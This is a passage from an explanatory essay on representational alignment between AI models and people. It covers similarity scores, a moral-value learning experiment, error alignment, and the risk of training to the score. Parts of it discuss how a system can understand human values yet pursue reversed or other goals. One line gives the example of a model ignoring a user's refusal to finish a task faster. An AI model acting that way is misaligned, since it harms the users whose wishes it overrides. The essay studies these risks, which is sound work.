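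These results may not apply to Turing RSA. Both studies measured alignment from the activations of image models, while Turing RSA uses a chatbot's ratings, which may not reflect its hidden states.

### Learning values from similar cases

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether human-like similarity judgments help a program learn moral judgments. They used 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay for a taxi ride and wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty, with 20 people rating each quality.

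A simple learning program then chose actions and received the average human rating, with a little noise, as its reward. It used a fixed similarity table from one of 20 language models. The program spent 1,000 steps learning from 25 of the actions, with ten to choose from at each step. It then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

In this simplified example with invented numbers, the program has learned that stealing a quarter rates 10 and paying for a coffee rates 80. It now considers refusing to pay for a taxi. If its table gives this action a similarity of 0.6 to stealing and 0.2 to buying coffee, a weighted average predicts a rating of

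(0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 80)/0.8 = 27.5,

and the program will probably avoid it. If the table has the two similarities the other way round, perhaps because taxis and coffee are both things people buy, the prediction is 62.5 and the program may well refuse to pay.

To check that similarity mattered, the researchers also ran the program with one table of human ratings and another based only on the length of each description. The results below are for morality, on the 25 new actions.

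| Source of the similarity table | Average rating of chosen actions | Choices rated below 50, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length of description | 51.6 | 438 |

Nobody had asked people to compare the actions morally, but their similarity ratings contained enough moral information for the program to avoid most bad choices.

With the language models' tables, better alignment also went with better moral choices among new actions. Alignment correlated at 0.63 with the average rating of the chosen actions and at −0.69 with the number of bad choices. The similarities between new and familiar actions mattered most, as alignment on those pairs alone correlated at 0.77 with the average rating, compared with 0.50 for pairs of familiar actions.

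The evidence for safer behaviour *during* learning is weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, better-aligned tables led to slightly more choices rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these choices were rated just under 50, and that seriously bad choices became rarer. Most of the published p-values are below 0.0001, including for correlations as low as 0.13. A correlation that small can't produce such a low p-value with only twenty models, so the tests probably counted repeated runs of each model as separate observations, which overstates the evidence.

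### Do scores on nouns carry over to moral cases?

The words in Turing RSA, such as cow and stove, have little moral content. Models match people much less closely on the 50 actions than on those words.

| Model | Turing RSA words | Moral actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.740 | 0.363 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.396 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.456 | 0.147 |

Part of the difference may come from the method. Wynn and colleagues asked people how *similar* the actions were, but asked the GPT models how *related* they were. The 67 words also fall into clear categories, which makes a high score easier to get. But a score of 0.74 on nouns doesn't guarantee a similar score on moral cases. Hong and colleagues' results also suggest this, because the models they studied differed from people most on emotion, animacy and socialness, which probably matter more to moral judgment than the properties of everyday objects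 do.

A low score on the actions doesn't imply bad choices, either. Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, choose the actions themselves. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run. The models' alignment scores correlated at only 0.1 with the average rating of their choices, partly because they made so few bad choices.

A better list of moral items would separate an action's topic from what makes it right or wrong. For example, it could include borrowing a car with permission, taking a car without permission, and the same two actions with a book. A model that sorts by topic will group the two car actions together, while one that sorts by consent will group the two cases of borrowing. A high score on such items would at least show that the model's representations reflect consent.

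### Knowing people's values without sharing them

The main objection to the argument is that a system can know exactly how people relate harm and consent and still pursue other ends. A con artist, for example, needs to understand trust much as his victims do. In Wynn and colleagues' main experiment, the researchers rewarded the program for choosing actions that people approved of, and it tried to choose them only for that reason.

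The mathematics shows how little the similarity table constrains the goal. Let y be the ratings that the program has received so far, measured from the midpoint of the scale. In the theory behind the experiment, the predicted ratings of new actions are

ŷ = K*ᵀK⁻¹y,

where K contains the similarities among familiar actions and K* those between familiar and new ones. Suppose someone reverses the reward, so that the program gains from whatever people condemn. Every number in y changes sign, and so does every prediction. The program now ranks the new actions in exactly the opposite order and finds the worst ones as accurately as it previously found the best.

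A human-like similarity table helps a program learn bad goals as efficiently as good ones. The alignment score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the similarities.

Defenders of the argument can reply that shared concepts are necessary for good behaviour, even if they aren't sufficient. A system told to get patients' consent will do the wrong thing if it treats silence as consent, even if its goal is to follow the instruction. Wynn and colleagues make a more modest claim, calling representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment.

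The reply is plausible for concepts but less so for scores. A system does need to tell consent from silence, but it doesn't need to give that difference the same weight as people do when rating similarity. GPT-4o's ratings of rocks gave little weight to hue, even though they contained information about it. Some image models with low alignment were also good at few-shot learning, which suggests that a system can learn well without organising things as people do.

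A high score on moral items would therefore make an AI system less likely to cause harm by misunderstanding what people mean, but no less likely to cause harm deliberately.

### What if developers train for the score?

Training can raise a score without producing the benefits that usually go with it. A chatbot trained on the human ratings for all 2,211 word pairs could reproduce those ratings without becoming more humanlike in how it organises other words. A model that scored 0.98, above the estimated noise ceiling of 0.94, would probably have learned the eight people's individual quirks. To catch less obvious cases, researchers would need to test new words and collect new ratings.

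The study of image models shows how to handle this problem by testing models on tasks that their training didn't target. The researchers trained the student models on human-like similarity judgments, so better scores on similar tasks were to be expected. Their tests of learning from one example and recognising unusual images are therefore more informative.

In their survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that higher alignment doesn't always lead to better performance or more human-like behaviour. They list alignment's effect on behaviour among the field's open problems. The U-shaped results suggest that raising a model's alignment from low to middling could make it generalise worse.

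Even a real improvement in alignment can have drawbacks. If people rate "nurse" as more similar to "woman" than to "man", a perfectly aligned model will do the same. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that aligned models may reflect or amplify social biases. They also point out that human representations are little help in some fields, such as protein folding and drug design. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the image-model study, describe human judgment as full of flaws and contradictions, and conclude that perfect alignment may not always be desirable.

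Developers would also have to decide whose judgments to use. Wynn and colleagues' value ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and people elsewhere may judge the same actions differently. Training on average judgments would hide these disagreements, and simulated participants already vary less than people do.

### Comparing mistakes instead

Error alignment is an alternative measure that compares the mistakes two systems make. Suppose a person and two image classifiers each label the same 100 pictures and get 80 right. Classifier A makes 15 of its 20 mistakes on pictures the person also gets wrong, while classifier B shares only 4 mistakes with the person, about as many as expected by chance. Both classifiers have the same accuracy, but A's mistakes are much more like the person's.

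*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) proposes two measures of error alignment, MA and CLES. Both correlated well with other measures of alignment, including some that compare representations. The results agreed with other recent findings that current image models are poorly aligned with people. The paper presents comparison with humans as a possible way to guarantee that AI systems are trustworthy, but calls for more studies before anyone uses error measures in place of representational ones.

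Error measures use decisions that a system makes in its ordinary work, so nobody has to collect thousands of similarity ratings. But they may become unreliable when systems make very few errors. If a person and a classifier each make one mistake in 100 pictures, there is almost nothing to compare. Error measures also require right answers, which don't exist for similarity ratings, such as a rating of 40 for cow and lettuce.

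More human-like mistakes aren't necessarily safer, either. They may be easier for people to anticipate, but a human reviewer is also more likely to miss them. Suppose the person in the example checks each classifier's labels and misses an error whenever he would have mislabeled that picture himself. He misses 15 errors in 100 with the more human-like classifier A, compared with 4 in 100 with classifier B.

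### Using the score alongside other tests

Accuracy tests, behavioural safety tests and similarity scores measure different things. An accuracy test measures how often a model gives the right answer. A behavioural safety test shows what the model does when it could cause harm, such as when ignoring a user's refusal would let it finish a task faster. A similarity score shows which cases the model treats as alike, including cases with no agreed right answer.

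The score is most useful for deciding what to test. If people rate borrowing a car with permission as very different from taking it without permission, and a model rates them as nearly the same, developers should test how the model acts when only permission differs. The individual pairs matter more here than the overall score, because a few serious disagreements would barely change a correlation over a thousand pairs.

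Developers could also repeat the ratings whenever they update a model. If the model rated pairs involving consent differently, that would be a reason to rerun the related safety tests, even if the overall score stayed the same. Developers would still need to run those tests if the ratings didn't change, because an update can change what a model does without changing how it rates similarity.
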